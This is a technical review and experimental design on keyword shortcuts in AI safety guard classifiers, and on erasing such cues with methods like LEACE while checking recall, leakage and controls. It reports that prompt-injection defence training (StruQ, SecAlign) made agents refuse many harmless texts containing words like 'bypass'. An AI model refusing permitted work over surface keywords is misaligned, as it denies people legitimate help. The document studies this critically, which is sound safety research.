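Balancing one word can unbalance others. If 20 of the 45 new twins contain "investigators" and no harmful prompt does, that word has an imbalance of 1 in the other direction. A guard could learn to treat it as a sign of safety and miss harmful requests that contain it. References to laws and agencies could become shortcuts in the same way.

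A word-count classifier could easily tell apart the halves of Schwarz's matched pairs, so this concern is realistic. Running the same kind of classifier on HaloGuard's twins would show how much their wording reveals, but the report does not include that test.

The developers tried to prevent such shortcuts by applying the same role-play framings, claims of authority and formatting to harmful and harmless prompts, so that none of these would predict the label. They also warn that overusing one safe style creates new shortcuts.

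They found one such shortcut in an early version, for which they had translated only the harmful prompts. That guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Translating both halves of each pair reduced the problem but did not solve it. In the final test across languages, the smaller guard flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English.

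*HaloGuard 1.0* partly attributes these high rates to the two groups having the smallest shares of harmful training examples. Its figures contradict this. The share is 28.7% for the first group and 30.1% for the second, but only 26.7% for the group of mostly European languages, where the guard flagged 16.2% of harmless prompts. Whatever the cause, pairing by meaning did not stop language from affecting the verdict.

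### How much keyword reliance remains in 2026

Other guards from 2026 try to reduce keyword reliance by changing how they reach a verdict. ARBITER, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) introduced in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, writes a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them. It flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and missed 3.0% of the harmful ones. Writing out the reasoning made it about ten times slower than a guard that only gives a verdict.

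Its successor, LR-GUARD, replaces the written arguments with 32 learned tokens that the model processes in one pass. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report that LR-GUARD flagged 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones.

These rates are low, but WildGuard's false positive rate on XSTest was already lower. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

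| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged (of 250) | Harmful prompts missed (of 200) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| ARBITER | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| LR-GUARD | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The reasoning guards miss fewer harmful prompts and raise more false alarms, but the total number of errors is almost the same. All three guards were trained on WildGuardMix, whose harmless prompts follow XSTest's categories, so XSTest is an easy test for them. On Aegis2, the version of LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix flagged 40.1% of harmless prompts, while a version trained on Aegis2 flagged 16.5%. Keyword reliance may not explain the whole difference, because Aegis2 may draw the line between harmful and harmless differently.

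Lek and colleagues took another approach with LLaDA-Guard. It hides parts of a prompt and tries to fill them in twice, once on the assumption that the prompt is harmful and once on the assumption that it is harmless. The guard then compares how probable the original words are in each case:

score = log *p*(prompt | harmful) − log *p*(prompt | harmless)

A positive score means "harmful". Every hidden word contributes to the score, which should make it harder for a single alarming phrase to determine the classification.

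The table shows how often LLaDA-Guard and other guards flagged harmless prompts in two test sets, NotInject and PHTest. Each NotInject column covers 113 inputs. PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Ranges cover different sizes of the same guard.

| Guard | NotInject, one trigger word | NotInject, two | NotInject, three | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
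| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–10% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 5% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 20% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 20–32% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 27–72% |

False alarms tend to rise with the number of trigger words, as expected if the guards rely on keywords. But the counts are small. Granite Guardian's 10.6% is 12 inputs, and WildGuard's 2.7% is three. WildGuard flags about 1% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 23% of PHTest's, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence of how a guard will handle other harmless prompts that sound alarming.

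ShieldGemma's low flagging rates mean little, because two of its three models averaged an F1 of only about 35% on test sets that mix harmful and harmless texts. LLaDA-Guard averaged 85%, so its clean NotInject result is more impressive. It still flags 12% of PHTest, more than either Llama Guard model.

It is also unclear how much its unusual scoring helps with keywords. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict a verdict directly, its F1 on XSTest prompts fell by only 0.2 points. They did not report that comparison for NotInject or PHTest.

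Smaller guards have the problem too. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that predicts both whether a text is harmful and what type of harm it contains. It flags the text if either prediction indicates harm. They say that the harm-type classifier sometimes reacts to surface cues in XSTest's responses. Adding this classifier lowered F1 on those responses from 75.0% to 74.3%. They list reducing sensitivity to harmless trigger words as future work.

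### Training that strengthened the shortcut

Safety training on both harmless and attack examples can make models rely more on keywords. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (March 2026) tested language models that developers had fine-tuned on such examples to resist prompt injection. These models are agents that carry out tasks with software tools, not guards, but a model that refuses harmless text because of a trigger word makes the same mistake as a guard that flags it.

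The test included 61 harmless technical texts that use security terms such as "bypass" and "override", and 289 attacks, many disguised or indirect. The original Llama-3-8B refused none of the harmless texts and 82.7% of the attacks. After training with the StruQ defence, it refused 70.5% of the harmless texts and 37.4% of the attacks. With another defence, SecAlign, it refused 24.6% of the harmless texts and 26.7% of the attacks.

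Li and Zhao argue that the training data tied certain words to attacks, so the models learned the words instead of the threat. That fits both results, but the rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the test around specific failures, including harmless texts that the original model accepts and the defended one refuses. StruQ also damaged the model more generally. In a separate test, 69.1% of the defended model's first actions on routine tasks were unusable.

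A newer defence, Meta SecAlign, refused only 0.2% of harmless texts, so defence training doesn't always have this effect. The 0.2% figure must come from a larger test set, because one refusal among 61 texts would be 1.6%.

### Choosing between pairs and erasure

An important advantage of matched pairs over erasure is that the guard can still use the keyword. Training on both "Where can I buy a bomb?" and "Where can I buy a bath bomb?" can teach a guard to read "bomb" in context. An eraser that removed every trace of "bomb" would leave two questions about buying something, with little to tell them apart.

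Training on matched pairs can also change how every layer of the guard uses a word, including the nonlinear layers that a linear eraser does not control. But it does not guarantee that the guard will ignore the word, and it does not help with words that nobody thought to balance.

Retraining can take fairly little computing time. HaloGuard's developers trained the smaller model in 8 hours and the larger one in 31, using two graphics processors. Writing, labelling and checking the pairs is probably harder, and has to be repeated when new topics or slang appear.

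Erasure avoids full retraining, and LEACE takes only seconds to fit, but someone still has to define the cue precisely. That is easy for "kill" and much harder for "sounds like a command". Erasure also needs balanced data, or it will remove information about harm along with the word. Fitting an eraser for one word still takes matched pairs, though it should take far fewer than training a whole guard.

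If a guard is a linear probe, retraining it on matched pairs is the obvious first step. This takes about as little compute as fitting an eraser, and it worked well on Schwarz's pairs, although wording may explain part of that success.

Erasure is easier to justify when the people running a guard have its weights but not its training data, as with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Fine-tuning such a guard only on new pairs could make it worse at tasks the pairs do not cover, whereas an eraser leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to switch off. An eraser could also quickly fix a problem with one word until the next version is ready.

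Linear erasure is also useful for words that should not affect the verdict by themselves, such as the name of a religion. Training on matched pairs only discourages a guard from relying on such a word, while linear erasure just before a linear verdict layer comes with a guarantee about average scores. But the guard may still need the name to recognise an attack on that religion's followers.

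## Designing and verifying keyword erasure for a guard

No published study seems to have erased keyword features from a guard for language models. The closest study erased them from classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Erasure helped, but retraining a single layer helped more, and the study did not check whether the classifiers had stopped using the erased words. A test on a guard would need that check and several others.

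### Erasing word cues from toxicity classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on about 269,000 comments from CivilComments, a public dataset. They looked for the classifiers' shortcuts in three steps:

1. GPT-4o read sample comments and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests kept the patterns that went with one label in two separate parts of the data.
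3. GPT-4o rewrote comments to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checked the label. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the predicted probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average.

Ten patterns passed. Seven concern social groups or prejudice, such as words for religions and races. The others are interjections, frequent use of "you", and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points.

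Ravuru and Srivastava then erased the patterns with LEACE. For comparison, they retrained only the classifier's last layer on data in which each pattern appeared equally often with both labels. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, by whether a comment is toxic and which of eight identities it mentions, and reported accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

| Classifier | Original | After LEACE | Last layer retrained on balanced data |
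|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.7% | 64.6% | 72.1% |

Retraining gained about twice as much as erasure. It also made BERT's predictions change 62% less when the patterns were edited out of a comment. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test LEACE this way, so its gains don't show that the classifier stopped using the words.

Erasure badly damaged BERT's ability to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2% when sentiment words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were the erased patterns. Yet editing those words out of reviews had changed its predictions by less than a percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the drop to LEACE erasing everything the model represents about sentiment, which it also infers from many other words. They ran this experiment only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point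 drop.

The name of a religion is weak evidence that a comment is toxic, while "terrible" is strong evidence that a review is negative. For a guard, alarming words could be either weak or strong evidence of harm, depending on the context. "Kill" is weaker evidence in questions about software than in questions about people.

Deleting words from the text itself has a similar drawback. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) replaced 17 identity terms in online comments with a placeholder. The toxicity classifier's accuracy fell, much more for some groups than for others. A test on a guard should therefore report results for each kind of prompt as well as the average.

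### Choosing the cue

The presence of a word is the easiest cue to define, because a text search can label every prompt. The search has to match whole words, since "skill" contains "kill", and it should include forms such as "killed". Labelling with a language model would add errors. When Ravuru and Srivastava compared Qwen3-32B's labels with those produced by code, the two agreed 94% of the time on whether a pattern was present, but only 85% for patterns that combined several conditions.

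A designer could also define the cue as an alarming tone, which would cover words nobody thought to list. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) measured how a RoBERTa toxicity classifier responds to tone. They filled the template "They are ___" with adjectives that people had rated from very negative to very positive, and averaged the representations of 50 sentences to get a direction for each rating level. Then they counted how many of 1,000 random tweets would get a higher toxicity score if their representations moved slightly in each direction.

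The share was 87% for very negative adjectives, 47% for negative ones and zero for neutral and positive ones. A direction made from random tweets also gave zero, so the classifier was not just reacting to any change. For the label "threat", however, even very negative adjectives gave only 1%. Tone may therefore matter for some kinds of harm and not for others, and measuring this in a guard before erasing anything would be sensible. Erasing tone is also riskier than erasing one word, because harmful requests often do sound negative. The film reviews show the risk of erasing a cue that is so closely tied to the task.

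Sentence form is the hardest cue to define. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the explicitly harmful wording from harmful prompts used to train chat models. Harmless questions that the models refused had representations closer to those of the remaining text than harmless questions they answered did. A guard could ignore "kill" and still react to the rest of a typical harmful request, such as "Write step-by-step instructions for".

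A first experiment should probably use word presence, with a list of about 30 alarming words. It could fit the eraser on twenty of them and use the other ten to test whether the eraser works on new words.

### Collecting the prompts

The eraser needs equal numbers of four kinds of prompt: harmful prompts with and without an alarming word, and harmless prompts with and without one. If most prompts with alarming words were harmful, the eraser could delete information about harm along with information about the words, a problem that Holstege and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both described.

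Harmless prompts with alarming words can come from twins like those in HaloGuard's training data, and harmful prompts without such words can come from indirect rewrites like Karne's. People should check both kinds, since a rewrite can easily change a prompt's intent.

The four groups should also match in length, language and the mix of questions and commands. Otherwise the eraser may delete those properties as well. All versions of one prompt should stay together, either in the fitting data or in the test data.

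Two thousand prompts, 500 of each kind, would be enough to estimate the average representations, which are all Mean Projection requires. LEACE also requires an estimate of how the coordinates vary together. A representation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million pairs of coordinates, and 2,000 prompts can vary along at most 1,999 directions, so LEACE would need many more prompts or a simplified estimate of the variation.

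### Placing the eraser

The safest place for a linear eraser is just before the verdict layer, at the token position from which the guard produces its verdict. No nonlinear step follows, so the guarantee about average scores applies. But the guard may have combined the keyword with its assessment of harm by this point, and the eraser can't separate them.

Erasing in a middle layer leaves the guard more layers to judge the cleaned-up prompt, but those layers could also rebuild the word. In most current language models, each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a guard that works this way, the positions for "How do I" in "How do I kill a Python process?" contain no trace of "kill", but every later position may.

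Suppose the eraser edits only the position of "kill", at layer 16. Attention heads in the first 15 layers may already have copied information about the word to "process" and to the question mark. Heads after layer 16 can carry it from there to the verdict. Even if no copy remains, the other words narrow down what was erased, because only a few verbs fit between "How do I" and "a Python process".

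The eraser should therefore edit every position from the alarming word onwards. Erasing at every later layer too, as concept scrubbing does, would make it harder for the guard to rebuild the word but would probably do more damage. Either way, a new probe at the guard's last layer can show whether the word has come back.

A linear eraser makes sense to try first because it is quick to fit and changes little. A nonlinear method such as MANCE++ is worth using only if the verdict still depends on the word after linear erasure. The choice of method also affects where in the guard the eraser can go. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator may return vectors with a different number of dimensions from the originals, and the guard's next layer could not accept those.

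### Deciding whether to refit the verdict layer

Refitting the verdict layer on the balanced prompts could improve the guard by itself, as it did for the toxicity classifiers. If an experiment erases and refits at the same time, we can't tell which step helped. A better experiment would test all four combinations of original or erased representations with a frozen or refitted verdict layer. Comparing the two guards with frozen layers shows what erasure does alone, and comparing the two with refitted layers shows whether erasure adds anything to refitting.

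*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) offers another way to limit the damage. It trained a hate-speech classifier on filtered representations and also trained it to match its own predictions on unfiltered ones. In a guard this could backfire, because some of the original predictions relied on the shortcut, and training the guard to match them would reward it for finding a substitute for the word. Saillenfest warns that erasing an attribute can push a model towards substitutes even without such training.

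Saillenfest also tried a gentler alternative to erasure on the biographies. MUtE can move a representation to where it would probably be if the person's gender were different. Training a profession classifier on 50,000 original representations and 50,000 of these altered copies reduced the TPR gap from 0.171 to 0.105 and accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. Erasing gender with the same method reduced the gap slightly further, to 0.091, but lowered accuracy by about ten points. The equivalent for a guard would be to refit the verdict layer on two versions of each prompt's representation, one with the word's usual effect and one without. This would train the guard to give both versions the same verdict without losing information at test time.

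### Measuring leakage without counting harm

Developers should check whether the word is gone by training new probes on the erased representations, including a linear probe, a small neural network, a decision-tree method and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They should report the highest accuracy among these probes.

The evaluation should report results separately for the ten words kept out of the fitting. If probes can no longer detect the 20 fitted words but easily detect the other ten, the eraser has learned those particular words and will not help with new ones.

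There is a trap in this test. Suppose half of the prompts contain an alarming word, and 80% of those are harmful, compared with 20% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With an alarming word | 80 | 20 |
| Without one | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a representation records only whether a prompt is harmful. A probe can still guess "alarming word" for every harmful prompt and "no alarming word" for every harmless one. It is right for 80 prompts in the first row and 80 in the second, or 80% of the total. Always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time, so the measured leakage is 30 points even though the erasure was perfect.

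Zero leakage on these prompts would be worse, because it would limit any guard that uses the erased representations to 70% accuracy, as calculated earlier.

The solution is to measure leakage on equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt. With 50 prompts in each cell, the probe that relies on harm is right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% comes from something other than harm. The probe's training data must be balanced as well. A probe trained on the unbalanced prompts may learn to rely on harm and miss a fainter trace of the word. It would then score close to 50% on balanced test data, making the leakage look lower than it is.

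### Changing only the word, or only the intent

Leakage does not show whether the guard uses the word, so the next test is to change prompts and compare the verdicts. When *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) removed attack-related trigger words from otherwise unchanged harmless prompts, guards against prompt attacks refused far fewer of them. Replacing a word is usually cleaner than deleting it, because deletion can leave a broken sentence that itself affects the verdict.

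Three kinds of edit are useful. The table uses invented numbers to show how they change a guard's harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, before and after a successful erasure.

| Edit | What it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop a Python process" to "kill a Python process" | Only the alarming word | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| "stop a Python process" to "halt a Python process" | A neutral word | +0.02 | +0.02 |
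| "kill a Python process" to "kill a person" | The intent | +0.40 | +0.82 |

The neutral edit shows how much the score moves when nothing important changes. After the erasure, adding the alarming word should move the score by about the same small amount. Changing the intent should still move it a lot, and this effect may grow because "kill a Python process" no longer starts with a high score.

This test is particularly important for guards that someone has already tried to fix. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) took sentences that are equally hateful whichever group they name and changed only the group. Of the classifiers it tested, one trained specifically to reduce bias had the largest shift in scores, up to 33.9% for Black people. Llama Guard 3's scores also shifted, but less in the larger version than in the smaller one.

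The edits need checking. A reviewer examined 100 rewritten texts that had passed Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic check and found that 94 still had the correct label and 98 no longer contained the pattern. An error rate of a few percent matters if the guard's remaining reaction to the word is equally small. GPT-4o also usually removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may include part of another's. To avoid this in a guard, each edit should change only one word.

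### Checking recall at a fixed false positive rate

The last of the three tests is whether the guard still recognises harmful prompts that contain no alarming words. Recall alone can mislead, because an eraser may shift all of the guard's scores up or down. Suppose the original guard catches 80% of these prompts and flags 4% of harmless ones, while the edited guard catches 84% but flags 9%. The edited guard looks better at finding harm, but if we raise its threshold until it also flags 4% of harmless prompts, it might catch only 75% of the harmful ones.

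Each guard needs its own threshold, set so that all the guards flag the same share of a separate sample of harmless prompts. A share of 4% would be reasonable for a first test. With the thresholds fixed, we can compare the guards' recall on the harmful prompts without alarming words and their false positive rates on the harmless prompts that contain such words.

An evaluation should also report recall on harmful prompts that contain alarming words. Recall may fall a little, since the words were real evidence of harm, but a large fall would mean that the guard had depended on them heavily or that the eraser had removed more than the words. Ravuru and Srivastava saw this trade-off with another of their methods. For each of the eight identities, it was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than a version that used a simpler list of insults as the cues.

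The test should include other languages. A direction fitted on the English "kill" may also encode the Spanish "matar", or something unrelated that a guard needs in Thai. Safety training does not always work best in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of chat models on harmful prompts in ten languages, and 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. The study measured refusals by chat models rather than classifications by guards.

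Zhang and colleagues also found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder than expected a prompt was in a particular language, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. Native speakers should therefore check the test prompts, especially those on which the erased guard does unusually well or badly. Each language should have its own threshold, because the same threshold may give different false positive rates across languages.

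### Controls

If recall falls after an erasure, the cause could be the loss of the word or general damage from editing the representation. The same problem arises in amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021 to study how language models use grammar. The method removes a property from a model's representations and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Its two controls are deleting the same number of random directions and giving the model the removed information back.

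*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on BERT with newer erasers. Before erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after erasing three grammatical properties and after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
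|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, the random control did even more damage than INLP, so the INLP column is not evidence that BERT depends almost entirely on them. This is probably because INLP used 779 and 765 projections for these properties. A standard BERT representation has only 768 dimensions, so deleting that many random directions leaves almost nothing.

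LEACE deleted 41, 45 and 12 directions. Deleting the same numbers of random directions had little effect, so we can attribute the drops after LEACE to the erased properties much more confidently. Mean Projection gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying it first because it needs less computation, though a few unusual examples can shift the averages it relies on.

For a guard, the random control should delete as many directions as the eraser does. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), a study of bias in predictions of how helpful a text is, includes a control that deletes 50 random directions. With only one or two directions, this control is too weak, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions usually carries so little information that almost any meaningful erasure will have a larger effect. A stronger control would erase an unrelated word about as common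 as the keyword, such as "boil". If that reduces false alarms as much as erasing "kill" does, the improvement has nothing to do with alarming words.

The second control from amnesic probing restores the erased property and checks whether accuracy recovers. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct grammatical labels again, accuracy returned to about 97% with LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87% with INLP for grammatical relations. INLP had evidently removed other information that the labels could not replace. The equivalent in a guard is to add one number to the erased representation, 1 if the prompt contains an alarming word and 0 if not, and refit the verdict layer. If recall recovers, it fell because the guard had relied on the word; otherwise, the eraser has probably damaged harm semantics. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that a drop in accuracy after erasure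 could mean either, and this control helps distinguish them.

The evaluation also needs to compare erasure with ordinary fine-tuning, because retraining beat LEACE on toxic comments. Both methods should use the same balanced prompts, so that neither benefits from better data.

The final control is brief further training, because guards receive updates. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can largely undo one well-known method for making language models forget hazardous knowledge. Two fresh copies of the edited guard should each get a short round of training. One should train on prompts without alarming words, since Kodama and colleagues found that even unrelated data can bring back a forgotten clause. The other should train on ordinary safety data, in which alarming words still predict harm. Repeating the word edits after each round shows whether the layers after the eraser have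 learned the shortcut another way.

### How many prompts the test needs

Small test sets can make these comparisons meaningless. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 10 of 250 harmless prompts, the number in XSTest. The observed rate *p* is 4%, and a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for the true rate is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *n* = 250 and *z* = 1.96, this gives 4.7% ± 2.5%, or about 2.2% to 7.2%. If erasure halves the false alarms to 5, the new interval is about 0.9% to 4.6%, which overlaps the first.

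Both guards classify the same prompts, so a paired comparison can detect a real difference even when their intervals overlap. It uses only the prompts on which their verdicts differ. If erasure corrects five false alarms and causes none, the probability of a result this one-sided arising by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six corrections it would be 3.1%, below the usual 5% limit. So even halving the false alarms on XSTest would fall just short of significance.

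If erasure cuts the true false-alarm rate from 4% to 2% and causes no new false alarms, running both guards on the same 400 harmless prompts would detect the drop about four times in five. If the guards ran on separate sets of prompts, each set would need about 1,140 to detect it as often. Real erasures will probably cause some new false alarms, which raises the number of prompts needed. Repetition also raises it, because 20 versions of the question about Python processes provide less information than 20 different questions.

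Measuring recall also takes a large sample. If a guard catches 90% of 1,000 harmful prompts, the 95% interval is roughly two points on either side. With 200 prompts it is more than four, which is too wide to rule out a loss that would matter in practice. A sensible final test would therefore use about 1,000 prompts of each of the four kinds, separate from those used to fit the eraser.

### Setting the criteria in advance

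With so many measurements, some will probably look good by chance, so researchers should decide what counts as success before running the test. The limits below are one reasonable choice for a guard that starts with a 4% false positive rate on ordinary prompts. Results between the two columns would be inconclusive.

| Measurement | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on harmless prompts with alarming words | Fall by at least half | Fall no more than after erasing an unrelated word |
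| Score change when only the alarming word changes | About the same as for a neutral word | At least half of its original size |
| Score change when only the intent changes | At least as large as before | Clearly smaller than before |
| Recall on harmful prompts without alarming words | Falls by at most 2 points | Falls by more than 5 points |
| Effect of the alarming word after further training | Stays small | Returns to at least half of its original size |

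The table omits leakage because a word can remain in a guard's representations without affecting its decisions. Claiming that the word has been removed from the representations also requires showing that the best new probe scores within about two points of 50% on balanced prompts, including for words left out of the fitting.

Passing one row is not enough. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, the version of WildGuard with only neurons switched off would have passed a test of whether refusal phrases change its verdicts but failed on recall. A guard can also keep its recall and show no leakage at the eraser's layer while the alarming word still changes its verdict. That would suggest that later layers had rebuilt the word, and the next step would be to move the eraser or edit more positions.

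Erasure could also meet every criterion and still do no better than fine-tuning on the same prompts. That would show that a guard doesn't need the shortcut, but developers who can easily retrain their guard would have little reason to choose erasure.
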